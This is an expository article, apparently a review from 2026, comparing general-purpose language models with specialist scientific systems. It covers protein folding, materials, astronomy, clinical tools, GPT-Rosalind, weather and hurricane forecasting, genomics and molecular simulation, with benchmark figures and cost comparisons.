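The agents also had trouble telling which of their attempts was better. Zheng and colleagues tested whether an agent could choose between two of its own predictions using either Rosetta, a long-established modelling program, or a force field, a formula for the energy of an arrangement of atoms. Both methods did barely better than chance. One of the main advantages of general-purpose models in mathematics is that they can make hundreds of attempts and use Lean or a careful judge to pick out a correct one. Extra attempts at a protein help little without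 a way to identify the best. AlphaFold learned from measured structures to estimate its own accuracy, but an agent without a trained network has no equivalent.

### Recall or reasoning?

By December, some commentators were announcing the end of specialist models such as AlphaFold. Ouyang (2026), in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, traces this idea to experiments with language models on inverse folding and to releases from Anthropic and OpenAI that showed some ability to predict structures. He also mentions an independent benchmark that tested current general-purpose models under the conditions of the early CASP contests, where they beat the best automated methods of the time.

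That last result is a low bar, because the early contests took place in the 1990s, when automated methods were poor. Their targets have also been public for decades, so a model may have seen the structures, or papers describing them, during training. The CASP16 structures are newer, but they were probably public before Fable 5.2's training ended, so the same problem applies to a lesser degree. Fable 5.2 scored 24.1 without databases, which suggests that it couldn't reproduce many of the CASP16 structures from memory.

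Ouyang had already tested whether an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos 5.1, could fold a protein as a human expert would. An expert might reason that a stretch of alternating oily and charged amino acids is probably a strand with one side facing the core, then work out which other strand it pairs with. To test this, Ouyang checked the model's written reasoning for signs that it was remembering a known protein. His title states his conclusion. A model may also use something it remembers without mentioning it, in which case recall would be more common than it appeared from the written reasoning.

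Some forms of recall are more useful than others. Memorising the structure of one famous protein won't help a model with a new one, but a model that recognises a protein's family and recalls its usual fold can predict the structure of any new member, as template methods do. Claude's training on protein sequences may help with this. Neither form of recall would produce a fold that no one has seen before.

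AlphaFold is open to some of the same criticism. AlphaFold 3 often predicts the same structure after damaging changes to as many as 40% of a protein's amino acids, although the real protein might no longer fold at all. It seems to rely more on resemblance to familiar structures than on the physics of the chain. But AlphaFold's use of what it learned carries over much better to proteins without a template, at least when they have enough relatives to align. The specialist is therefore still more accurate, even if no model folds proteins by reasoning about physics.

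Specialist systems led the latest contest, CASP17, which ended in Rome in November 2026. A joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single proteins and complexes of antibodies with their targets, according to 新华网's *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (2026). Its system, EnsembleFold, gathers extra evolutionary information, runs several prediction engines side by side and uses a separate quality check to select the best structure. Claude similarly combined design tools in August, but EnsembleFold follows a fixed procedure with no general-purpose model directing it.

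## Language models tuned to one science against general ones

Most of the comparisons so far have been between a language model and a different kind of program. Claude and ESMFold2, for example, differ in architecture, training data, output and budget, so a win for either doesn't show which difference mattered. A domain-tuned language model is more similar to its general-purpose rivals because it began as a general-purpose model. If its developers also test the original model, the difference between the two scores measures the effect of the tuning.

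### How domain tuning works

Domain tuning has up to three stages, and most developers use at least two. *FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two stages in detail. Its materials science model was built from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open general-purpose model from Alibaba with 35 billion parameters.

The first stage is continued pretraining, in which the model keeps predicting the next token, as in its original training, but mostly on text from the field. Chen and colleagues used 10.94 billion tokens, 78.5% of them from papers on composites and two-dimensional materials such as graphene.

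In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers to questions. Chen and colleagues used 133,000 examples, including 23,000 about materials. A much larger general-purpose model wrote many of the materials questions from published papers, then answered them without access to the papers. Chen and colleagues kept its written reasoning only when the final answer was right.

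The third stage is reinforcement learning on the field's own tasks. One common method has the model attempt each question several times and compares every attempt with the group's average:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose a model tries four times to identify the biochemical pathway that a stretch of DNA affects, and one attempt is right. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training makes the steps in the right attempt more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all four attempts are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

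Chen and colleagues used a different final step, which they call self-distillation. A frozen copy of the model receives a problem together with experimental evidence about it, while the model in training receives only the problem and learns to match the copy's probabilities. This trains the model to answer as if it had the evidence, which it won't have during a test.

### What tuning can damage

A model uses the same weights for everything it does. Training on materials science papers changes those weights to predict such papers better, but doesn't penalize the model for getting worse at algebra. Researchers call this kind of loss of ability catastrophic forgetting.

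The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing some general text back in. When Chen and colleagues left it out in trials on small models, the models' Chinese, mathematics and programming deteriorated throughout training. A 10% share of general text didn't prevent this, but 15 to 25% did, with little effect on how well the models predicted materials papers, so the researchers chose 20%. Their finished model averaged 79.8% on six general tests, compared with 79.0% for Alibaba's own release, though it lost 2.3 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that Google's medical model, MedGemma, also had only minor losses on general tests compared with Gemma 3 models of the same size.

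Forgetting can also hurt the task the developers care about. A protein model that no longer follows instructions reliably will fail questions it could otherwise answer. *LiveProteinBench* (Rong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that protein and biomedical models were more likely than general-purpose ones to give an invalid or wrongly formatted answer.

A model tuned to one science is therefore usually still a general one. Besides the replay, more than 80% of Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning examples came from outside materials science, including mathematics, programming and ordinary conversation.

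### Galactica and BloombergGPT

Meta trained Galactica (November 2022), a well-known early science model, from scratch on 106 billion tokens of papers, textbooks, reference works and other scientific material. It had 120 billion parameters and beat larger general-purpose models of its day on several technical tests. It also wrote false science in a confident academic style, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later.

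Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a finance model with 50 billion parameters, in March 2023. About half of its training text was financial and the rest was general. It did better than open models of similar size on financial tasks, but OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier that month, and researchers soon found that GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on several of the same tests. A specialist model that leads others of its size and date can quickly fall behind a larger or newer general-purpose model, so more recent comparisons should also be checked for model size and age.

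### Tests that general-purpose models win

General-purpose models beat tuned ones by wide margins in three recent tests, which cover laboratory science, astronomy and proteins.

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about experimental evidence in chemistry, biology and materials science. A model might have to say what a spectrum, a gel image or a microscope picture proves. The 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3%, while the four science-tuned models averaged 25.0%.

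*Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (Lama, Das and colleagues, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2026) tested models on 204 questions without images from the US astronomy olympiad. The models wrote out full answers, and GPT-5 graded each one as right, partly right or wrong.

Rong and colleagues wrote about 1,800 multiple-choice questions on 12 protein tasks, such as finding an enzyme's active site. They used only proteins that had experimental support and first became public after the start of 2025, to keep the answers out of the models' training data.

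| Test | Best tuned model | Score | Best general-purpose model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science Edge Evaluation | Intern-S2 Preview-397B | 29.0% | Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% |
| Astronomy olympiad | AstroSage 70B | 33.3% | GPT-5.5 | 70.8% |
| LiveProteinBench | BioMedGPT-R1 | 31.8% | GPT-5 | 60.7% |

Size explains some of this. The three tuned models on LiveProteinBench have 8, 10 and 17 billion parameters, while the open general-purpose model DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. But size can't explain all of it, because Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen3 did almost as well with 8 billion parameters as with 32 billion. The larger version scored 40.2%, well ahead of all three tuned models. The tuned models were also older than GPT-5, and they lost some marks to formatting failures. BioMedGPT-R1's one good result was on questions about which biological process a protein takes part in, where it scored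 45.6% and came fourth of the 17 models.

The astronomy models are at an even greater disadvantage. They belong to the generation of Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1, which date from 2024, and Lama and colleagues say that none is a tuned version of one of the strongest current general-purpose models. AstroSage 70B scored about the same as GPT-OSS 20B, a newer general-purpose model with less than a third of its parameters. But when Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same answers instead, GPT-OSS 20B rose to 48.8% and AstroSage only to 36.3%. The olympiad problems are public, so some models may have seen them in training.

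All four science-tuned models tested on Science Edge Evaluation come from a single series, Intern, so the 25.0% reflects one developer's work as much as the effect of tuning. Two of them have 35 and 397 billion parameters, according to their names, while the general-purpose Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Han and colleagues tested three of the leading general-purpose models at their default settings and at maximum reasoning, but reported only the maximum-reasoning results. However, they counted Claude's refusals to answer some biology questions as errors, which lowered the general-purpose average a little.

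The test also depends heavily on reading figures correctly. Misreading a figure was typically the most common cause of error, accounting for a third of the median model's mistakes. A science-tuned model could have the relevant chemical knowledge and still lose marks by misreading a peak. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't separate the effect of specialisation from differences in scale, training and settings.

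### Clinical tools

The most commercially important comparison is in medicine. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone compared two clinical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes OpenEvidence as a language model trained on medical literature and reports the company's estimate that 40% of physicians use it.

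The first part used 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Gemini got 97.4% right and GPT 94.2%, according to The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world*. OpenEvidence got 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. The gap was wider on 500 realistic health conversations from HealthBench. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives scores of 88.0% for GPT, 79.3% for Gemini, 77.0% for Claude, 62.6% for OpenEvidence and 61.3% for UpToDate. OpenAI created HealthBench, which may have helped GPT.

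The study's peer reviewers objected that the general-purpose models had probably seen both sets of questions in training. Oermann and colleagues therefore added 100 questions based on real questions from physicians. Three physicians rated each answer without knowing which system had written it, and they also preferred the general-purpose models. This comparison is the most convincing part of the study, though Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT pointed out to Spichak that such ratings favour fluent, conversational answers.

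OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, saying the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest because they had asked for access to its model to build a competing product. Oermann replied that they had disclosed their interests as the rules required. In a later preprint, OpenEvidence beat the general-purpose models, but the company had helped develop and carry out the data collection and had paid the physicians who judged the answers. Neither study isolates the effect of tuning, because it's unclear how large or recent the models inside the two products are, and a product may also do worse because of how it searches the literature or how short it keeps its answers.

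Ido Wolf, who directs the oncology division at Ichilov Medical Center in Tel Aviv, writes in the Jerusalem Post article that when his team tried to limit models to a fixed set of medical literature and guidelines, the answers weren't necessarily better and were sometimes worse. He gives no figures, but his team's approach is closer to domain restriction than anything in the study.

Medically tuned models don't always trail general-purpose ones. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that MedGemma, with 27 billion parameters, frequently ranked second, while the other medical models did no better than several general-purpose ones. According to the paper, these results don't show that medical tuning is ineffective, because the models also differed in generation and scale. MedGemma's smaller version, with 4 billion parameters, cost 500 times less to run than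 the most expensive model its developers compared it with, so a hospital might reasonably accept a slightly lower score to save money.

### Separating the tuning from the starting model

The gap between a tuned model and its rival has two parts:

tuned − rival = (tuned − base) + (base − rival)

Developers make a specialist by tuning a general-purpose model, called the base. The gap between the specialist's score and another general model's is the sum of what the tuning added and how far ahead or behind the base already was. A leaderboard usually shows only the total, so a specialist can look bad either because tuning doesn't work or because its developers started from a weak model.

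Two of the studies make it possible to separate the parts. Lama and colleagues compared each astronomy model with the closest general-purpose model of its size, and Chen and colleagues tested their materials model against Alibaba's release of the same Qwen model. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Tuned model | Rival | Total gap | From tuning | From the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
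| FrontierMat-Model | GPT-6 Astra | +1.7 | +18.7 | −17.0 |
| AstroSage 70B | GPT-5.5 | −37.5 | +7.4 | −44.9 |
| AstroSage 8B | GPT-5.5 | −60.8 | +8.3 | −69.1 |
| AstroLLaMA 3 8B | GPT-5.5 | −62.5 | −3.7 | −58.8 |

Tuning seems to have helped AstroSage 70B. It does poorly when judged by the total gap, but that deficit comes entirely from its base model. AstroLLaMA is the only model in the table that scored lower than its general-purpose counterpart, though it looks only slightly worse than AstroSage 8B on a leaderboard.

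The measured benefit of specialization depends heavily on which general model is used for comparison. Lama and colleagues compared AstroSage 8B, which scored 10.0%, with the plain version of Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 1.7%. That was lower than the score of a much smaller Llama that Meta had trained to follow instructions. The plain version mostly just continues text, so AstroSage's 8.3-point gain may largely reflect learning to answer questions at all. Llama 3 8B Instruct, an older model that does follow instructions, scored 12.0%. The gain for the 70B model is more believable because it was compared with an instruction-following model.

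Science Edge Evaluation doesn't compare its science-tuned models with their base models, so its 12-point gap can't be divided this way. Tuning may have raised or lowered the scores of all four models.

### What the materials model learned

FrontierMat is a set of 330 multiple-choice problems based on real studies in materials science. One of them lists the measured strengths of seven carbon-fibre composites with different braiding patterns and angles, and the model must choose the strength of an eighth. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, as Alibaba released it, scored 36.7%, and the tuned model scored 55.4%. GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest commercial models, scored 53.7%, with a margin of error from 48.9% to 58.4%. The tuned model therefore did about as well as Astra, although it uses only 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

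Some of the gain from tuning may be exam technique. About five-sixths of it came from the 232 problems with more than one correct option, where a single wrong choice brings the score to zero. If the right answer is A and B, a model gets 1 for choosing both, 0.5 for choosing only A, and 0 for choosing A, B and C. This scoring favors caution. Four of the five leading general-purpose models chose every correct option but added a wrong one on 35 to 49% of these problems. GPT-6 Astra did so on 19% and the tuned model on 5%.

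The tuned model was trained on questions of this type, with every option marked right or wrong, so it may have learned when to leave an option out. Knowing when to do so is partly a scientific skill, because researchers also have to know which conclusions the data don't support. But a general-purpose model might gain some of this ability from one sentence in the prompt explaining how the marking works.

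A trial on a much smaller Qwen model gives another reason for caution. Self-distillation raised its score by 23.5 points on new questions generated the same way as the training material, but by only 2.5 points on FrontierMat. The two tests used different marking rules and length limits, so the gains aren't directly comparable, but the difference is large. Chen and colleagues also trained their model mainly on composites, which make up a large share of the FrontierMat problems.

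Still, the model learned some materials science. It gained 8.6 points on MSQA and 14.0 on MatSciBench, two materials tests written by other groups. Chen and colleagues didn't include a copy of the model trained for just as long on other subjects, which would show how much of the improvement came from materials papers and how much from extra training of any kind.

### Where tuning pays

In *Reasoning4Sciences*, Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues (2026) surveyed the use of reasoning models in 28 disciplines and concluded that small specialised models often outperform much larger general ones. They suggest that a general-purpose model uses much of its capacity for casual conversation and many languages, while a specialist can use all of its capacity for one field and check its reasoning against that field's databases. Two of their examples, the chemistry model RetroDFM-R and AstroSage 70B, were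 ahead when their developers reported the results but have since lost their leads. General-purpose models have overtaken RetroDFM-R on new molecules, and AstroSage 70B scored less than half as much as GPT-5.5 on the olympiad problems.

A specialist model's lead should last longer if it depends on information that general-purpose models can't get from public text, such as scientists' opinions of unpublished ideas. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists with recent preprints to rate hypotheses that 26 language models had generated from the puzzles in those scientists' own papers. More than 5,000 scientists gave usable ratings of how novel, feasible and probable the hypotheses were.

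Bao and colleagues used these ratings to tune Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model with 14 billion parameters, as a judge. The judge gives each hypothesis a score, and the chance that a scientist prefers hypothesis A to hypothesis B is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

where *a* and *b* are the two scores. If A scores one point higher, *P* is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to raise the probability of the choices that scientists actually made.

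On new pairs of biology hypotheses, the tuned judge agreed with the scientist 69% of the time about novelty, 62% about feasibility and 67% about probability. The best ready-made judging model agreed 49% to 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Independent reviewers of conference papers agree only 61% of the time, so the tuned judge's scores probably can't rise much further.

The general-purpose judges gave nearly every idea a fairly good score, which makes it hard to tell which of two ideas is better. This problem has little to do with science. When Bao and colleagues asked them to compare two ideas directly, the judges did better, agreeing with the scientists 53 to 61% of the time. The judges were models from 2025, and newer ones might do better still.

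Bao and colleagues also compared judges tuned on one field with a judge tuned on all the fields together. The single-field judges did slightly better in fields with plenty of ratings. This is one of the few direct tests of narrowing the data while keeping the starting model the same, though the starting model was a broadly trained Qwen model.

### GPT-Rosalind

Most tuned models come from small teams that start from an older or weaker model. GPT-Rosalind doesn't have that handicap, because OpenAI specialised its own flagship. The company introduced the series in April 2026 for biology and drug discovery, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). The June version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, is GPT-5.5 with further training on life-science data. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares the two models:

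| Test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work, from private data | 63.2% | 55.8% |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab protocols | 53.3% | 44.1% |
| Life-science research tasks | 63.4% | 58.8% |
| Medicinal chemistry | 27.5% | 25.1% |
| Genomics analysis | 21.6% | 20.4% |
| Troubleshooting published lab protocols | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 51.2% | 53.7% |
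| Designing DNA that binds to given proteins | 13.6% | 13.8% |

The gains are modest, much smaller than the 18.7 points on FrontierMat. GPT-5.5 probably had less to learn from more biology data than a small open model had to learn from materials papers. The largest improvements came on unpublished laboratory procedures, which are unlikely to be in the training data of general-purpose models. On those, Rosalind beat GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 49.6% and uses roughly ten times as much computation to answer. Rosalind did slightly worse than the model it came from on virology, which OpenAI hadn't specifically trained it on.

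OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* also emphasises efficiency. Rosalind used 31% fewer tokens than GPT-5.5 on the genomics test. For a laboratory that runs many long analyses, that reduction may matter more than the extra 1.2 points of accuracy.

OpenAI designed several of these tests itself and says it uses the one on research tasks to guide its work on the model. Joy Jiao of OpenAI told R&D World that outside experts wrote the marking criteria and that GPT-5.5 applied them. GPT-5.5 sometimes refuses sophisticated biology questions, and OpenAI trained Rosalind not to, so part of the improvement may come from Rosalind answering questions that GPT-5.5 would decline.

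Because Rosalind answers those questions, OpenAI offers it only to organisations it has vetted. OpenAI doesn't confine the model to biology, and says its abilities in other fields are comparable to GPT-5.5's. The policy therefore restricts access to a general system, and an approved laboratory loses almost nothing under it. For most of the biology in these tests, the laboratory gets a slightly better model than the public does.

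## Weather forecasting and other fields where specialists lead

The domain-tuned models compete directly with general-purpose models because both answer questions in words. Specialists have a much more secure lead in scientific tasks that require huge tables of numbers as output. AlphaFold's lead in structure prediction is one example, but weather forecasting is a better one because each new day tests the models on weather they could not have trained on.

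### How a learned weather model works

A conventional forecast starts from a description of the atmosphere at one moment. A supercomputer uses the equations of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change over the next few minutes, then repeats this step until it reaches the day being forecast. A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network trained on past weather.

Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, describe the design that Google DeepMind now uses, called FGN. It covers the globe with a grid of about a million points, a quarter of a degree apart. Each point has 84 values: six quantities, such as temperature and wind, at each of 13 heights, and six more at the surface. One state of the atmosphere is therefore about 87 million numbers. The model makes a forecast as follows:

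1. It takes the current state and the one from six hours earlier, which together show how the weather is changing.
2. It predicts the state six hours ahead.
3. It treats that prediction as the new current state and repeats the step. Sixty steps make a 15-day forecast.
4. It runs the whole forecast again with different random noise, which gives another possible future.

The noise is a list of 32 random numbers that slightly changes how the network behaves. The same list applies everywhere on the globe, so the changes are consistent with each other. If one run pushes a storm north, for example, its winds and low pressure move together. DeepMind also trained four separate copies of the network and divides the runs among them, since each copy learned slightly different things.

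Most of the training data came from ERA5, a record of past weather from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The Centre combined decades of observations with a physics-based model that fills in where measurements are missing. DeepMind then trained the network further on the starting states that the Centre has used for its own forecasts since 2016. The learned model therefore still depends on conventional forecasting for both its training data and the description of current weather from which it starts.

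In training, the network makes two predictions, *x*₁ and *x*₂, of each value. If the true value is *y*, the score is

(|*x*₁ − *y*| + |*x*₂ − *y*|)/2 − |*x*₁ − *x*₂|/2

and lower is better. Suppose the temperature turns out to be 20°C. Predictions of 18 and 23 score 2.5 − 2.5 = 0, because the truth lies between them. Predictions of 22 and 25 score 3.5 − 1.5 = 2, and two predictions of 23 score 3. The network can't get a good score just by spreading its guesses widely, because both come from the same random process and would often land far off on the same side. It does best on average when the spread of its predictions matches the real uncertainty.

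### DeepMind's hurricane model

Hurricanes are hard to forecast because their path depends on air currents thousands of kilometres long, while their strength depends on what happens in a small area around their centre. Forecasters have therefore used coarse global models for the path and detailed local ones for the strength.

In August 2026 DeepMind published a single model for both in *Nature*. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the company trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and expert records of almost 5,000 past storms. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain DeepMind compares to about a decade of normal progress. The model's grid points are 28 kilometres apart, which should be too coarse to show the core of a hurricane properly, and DeepMind says that nobody fully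 understands why it predicts strength so well. The storm records probably help, since they give the measured wind speed directly.

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center are harder to beat than other models, because they can consult all of them, including DeepMind's. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts did, by as much as 30% five days ahead. It had also led at most forecast ranges in 2025. It predicted storms' strength only about as well as the official forecasts did, and HCCA, a method that combines several models and corrects their biases, did better than both.

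The centre's forecasters deliberately give up some accuracy by moving the predicted path gradually instead of following every change in the models, because officials may have to order an evacuation based on the forecast. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest errors in predicting its path, but its predictions shifted far more than the official forecast. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that for Hurricane Isaias, a month later, the model correctly pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana. Isaias is only one storm, but this result fits those for the season.

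Other learned models are worse at predicting strength. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, describe a persistent tendency to predict storms that are too weak. Lowry reports that the European Centre's AI model did worse on strength in 2025 than a forecast based only on what past storms typically did. The Centre's correction, introduced in August, cut the model's error to a third of its previous level in tests on 2025 storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) also finds errors in strength and in estimates of uncertainty among recent models that predict a storm's location better than conventional forecasts do.

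Some of the competition in predicting storm strength comes from systems narrower than DeepMind's. In *TC-Next*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that takes satellite images and another model's weather forecast and predicts only a storm's path and strength. When they applied it to DeepMind's general weather forecasts for the 2025 western Pacific season, its average error in strength was lower than that of DeepMind's own storm predictions at every range they tested, though the longest was only 24 hours.

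### Can a language model forecast the weather?

Nobody seems to have published a test that gives a general-purpose language model the current state of the atmosphere and compares its forecasts with those of a system like DeepMind's. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models in forecasting generally, concludes that current evidence doesn't establish that they extend series of numbers more accurately than specialist forecasting models do. It also cites a study that removed the language model from several forecasting systems built around one and found that accuracy stayed the same or improved.

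The closest thing to a test for weather is an experiment by Varambally, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Zephyrus*. They wrote 2,230 questions, ranging from simple look-ups to forecasts and the detection of extreme events. GPT-5-Mini got 17% right from the question text alone. When it could write programs that used past weather data, a climate simulator and a specialist forecasting model called Stormer, it got 58.5% or 61.2%, depending on whether it could review its results and revise its approach.

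GPT-5-Mini could only guess from general knowledge without data, and could leave the forecasting to Stormer when it had data, so this comparison doesn't measure how well it forecasts by itself. The result does show that an agent can make a specialist system much easier to use, at least for simple questions. On the hardest group of tasks, which included writing full forecast reports, the agents got only 14 to 38% right, and every model failed at global climate outlooks for the next three months. The models date from 2025, so current ones may do considerably better. *AFDBench* (2026) found a similar weakness when language models without special training wrote the discussions that accompany US forecasts. Their prose was generic and not fully based on the weather data they had received.

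The amount of data is a serious obstacle. If each number took three tokens, a language model would have to write about 260 million tokens to describe the atmosphere six hours from now. That is about a thousand times the limit Anthropic set for each of Claude Opus 5's olympiad proofs, and a 15-day forecast has 60 such steps. The model could write a program to produce the numbers instead, as coding agents did for protein folding. But the best program would probably train a neural network on ERA5, and that network would be another specialist system.

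Language models can beat specialist systems at some kinds of numerical forecasting. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) tests forecasts that depend on a planned change, and frontier language models beat specialist time-series models that could also take the change into account, even when the change went beyond anything in the past data. One such problem would be predicting a shop's sales after it cuts a price to a level it has never tried. The sales record is short, and knowing how customers react to prices helps a great deal. Weather forecasting can involve 87 million measurements that follow the laws of physics, and knowledge from written text helps much less with those.

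### Genomes and forces between atoms

Specialist systems also do most of this kind of work in genetics and molecular simulation. Their developers have mostly compared them with other specialist systems, so the size of their lead over general-purpose models is unknown.

DeepMind's AlphaGenome takes up to a million letters of DNA and predicts thousands of laboratory measurements, such as how actively a cell copies each gene into RNA. To judge a mutation's effect, a researcher runs the model on the original and mutated sequences and compares the predictions. If the predicted activity of a nearby gene falls by half, the mutation may have disrupted DNA that controls the gene. In 2025 DeepMind reported that AlphaGenome had beaten the best other models on 22 of 24 tests of predicting measurements from a sequence, and matched or beaten them on 24 of 26 tests of predicting the effects of mutations.

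Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in the same year, learns from DNA alone. It trained on 9.3 trillion letters from all the main branches of life and predicts each letter from those before it, as ProGen3 does with amino acids. Evo 2's lead may be less secure than AlphaGenome's. Claude Fable 5.2 overtook ProGen3 after learning from protein sequences, and a developer could add DNA to a general-purpose model's training in the same way. AlphaGenome is closer to the weather models, because its training data include laboratory measurements at millions of positions along the genome, and hardly any of those measurements appear in ordinary text.

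In simulations of molecules, the task is to predict the force on every atom, move the atoms a tiny distance and repeat. Quantum mechanics gives good forces, but each calculation is slow. A learned model trains on a large set of finished calculations and predicts the energy *E* of any new arrangement. The force on an atom in the direction *x* is then

*F* = −d*E*/d*x*

so an atom moves towards positions where the energy is lower. Meta and its partners published a training set in 2025, Open Molecules 2025, with more than 100 million of these calculations. It took about six billion processor-hours to make, or around 60 hours for each arrangement. Berkeley Lab, one of the partners, says that models trained on data like this can produce similar answers 10,000 times faster.

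Speed matters because a simulation typically advances by about a femtosecond (a millionth of a nanosecond) per step. Simulating one nanosecond, which is short even for a protein's movements, takes a million predictions, each of which depends on the one before. A learned model that needs a hundredth of a second per step would finish in under three hours, while a language model that needs ten seconds per step would take almost four months, even if it predicted the forces perfectly.

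### The cost of a prediction

Several features of weather, gene activity and atomic forces favour specialist systems. The data are numbers that people rarely write about, so training on internet text teaches a model little about them. The records are also large and consistent, because instruments or physical calculations produce them in a standard form. The antibody specialists, by contrast, had only 246 examples. Users also often need thousands or millions of predictions, which rules out any method that costs a dollar per prediction.

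Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes a protein binder campaign in which Claude could spend $10,000 on computation for each target. Anthropic equates this to about 2,500 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or $4 an hour. DeepMind's model makes a 15-day weather forecast in just under a minute on one of Google's AI chips, which would cost around 7 cents if the hourly price is about the same. Nvidia reports that OpenFold3, an open model similar to AlphaFold 3, takes 79.4 seconds on an H100 to predict a structure with 1,024 amino acids, or 41.6 seconds with Nvidia's faster code. The table compares these costs with those of the language-model runs in mathematics and physics.

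| Job | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| One 15-day weather forecast | 7 cents |
| One protein structure, OpenFold3 | 5 to 9 cents |
| One olympiad problem, GPT-5.6 Sol | 54 cents |
| One Putnam problem in Lean, Numina-Lean-Agent | up to $50 for most problems |
| The nine-loop amplitude, Claude Fable 5.1 | $1,000 to $2,000 for each route |

The table compares different jobs, so it doesn't show what a weather forecast from a language model would cost. It does show why a price that is trivial in one field can be prohibitive in another. A one-time cost of $2,000 is acceptable for a calculation that physicists had thought too hard. But DeepMind now runs 1,000 scenarios for each cyclone, to catch rare cases such as a storm that suddenly strengthens, and forecasters want a new set every six hours. Each set costs about $70, at 7 cents per scenario. It would cost $540 at the price of an olympiad problem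 and $50,000 at the price of a Putnam problem.

Callaway and Naddaf report that Biohub used ESMFold2 to predict 1.1 billion protein structures. At 54 cents each, the predictions would have cost about $600 million.

A specialist model can also take little compute to train. Each of FGN's four networks has about 180 million parameters and took 490 chip-days to train. Even if the chips had run at full speed throughout, all four together would have used roughly 10<sup>23</sup> operations, about a hundredth of Aguirre's lower estimate for a leading language model of early 2025. A weather service that wants only forecasts therefore has no reason to pay for a general-purpose model to make them. DeepMind has released the hurricane model's code and weights, so the service can start from those.

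### General agents that speed up specialists

A general-purpose model can still help in these fields by improving the specialist's software. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that in just under four weeks Claude had sped up more than 30 open models for predicting and designing biological molecules, making them about four times as fast on average. The work began because the binder campaign had cost more than most protein designers could afford. Horsman puts the campaign's multi-target run at 12,500 H100-hours, or $50,000 at Anthropic's price, and thinks laboratory tests of the designs probably cost at least another $100,000.

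There is a lot to speed up because structure predictors do so much repetitive work. To adjust one entry in its table of amino-acid pairs, a program like AlphaFold considers that pair together with each of the other amino acids. A protein of 1,000 amino acids has a million pairs and a billion such triples. Doubling the protein's length multiplies the pairs by four and the triples by eight. In NVIDIA's timings on its newer B300 chip, going from 1,024 to 2,048 amino acids raised the time from 49 seconds to 300.

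A programmer can reduce this time without changing what the model has learned. Simple code often calculates an intermediate table, writes it to the chip's main memory and reads it back for the next step. Combining the steps keeps the numbers in the small, fast memory beside the processor. A programmer can also process a large table in pieces, so the chip never has to hold all the temporary results at once. Claude also produced a low-memory version that can handle more than 10,000 units (amino acids, DNA letters and the atoms of small molecules) on a single machine with several chips. At that size, the table of pairs has at least 100 million entries, each a list of numbers.

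This work suits an agent because the agent can check its own results. It runs the old and new programs on the same protein, confirms that the answers agree closely enough and compares the times. Anthropic says an internal, general-purpose research model did the work on the 30 models. Mythos 5.1 had earlier sped up seven models by up to 2.5 times, so the newer model seems better at this work, although the two sets of software differed.

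The significance of a fourfold gain depends on how well people had already tuned the code. NVIDIA's library speeds up the structure predictor by 1.9 times for 1,024 amino acids on an H100 and by 3.1 times for 2,048 on a B300, so specialist engineers had already found a good part of the possible speedup in some models. Claude's advantage was probably breadth, because few laboratories can spare an expert in chip programming for one model, let alone 30.

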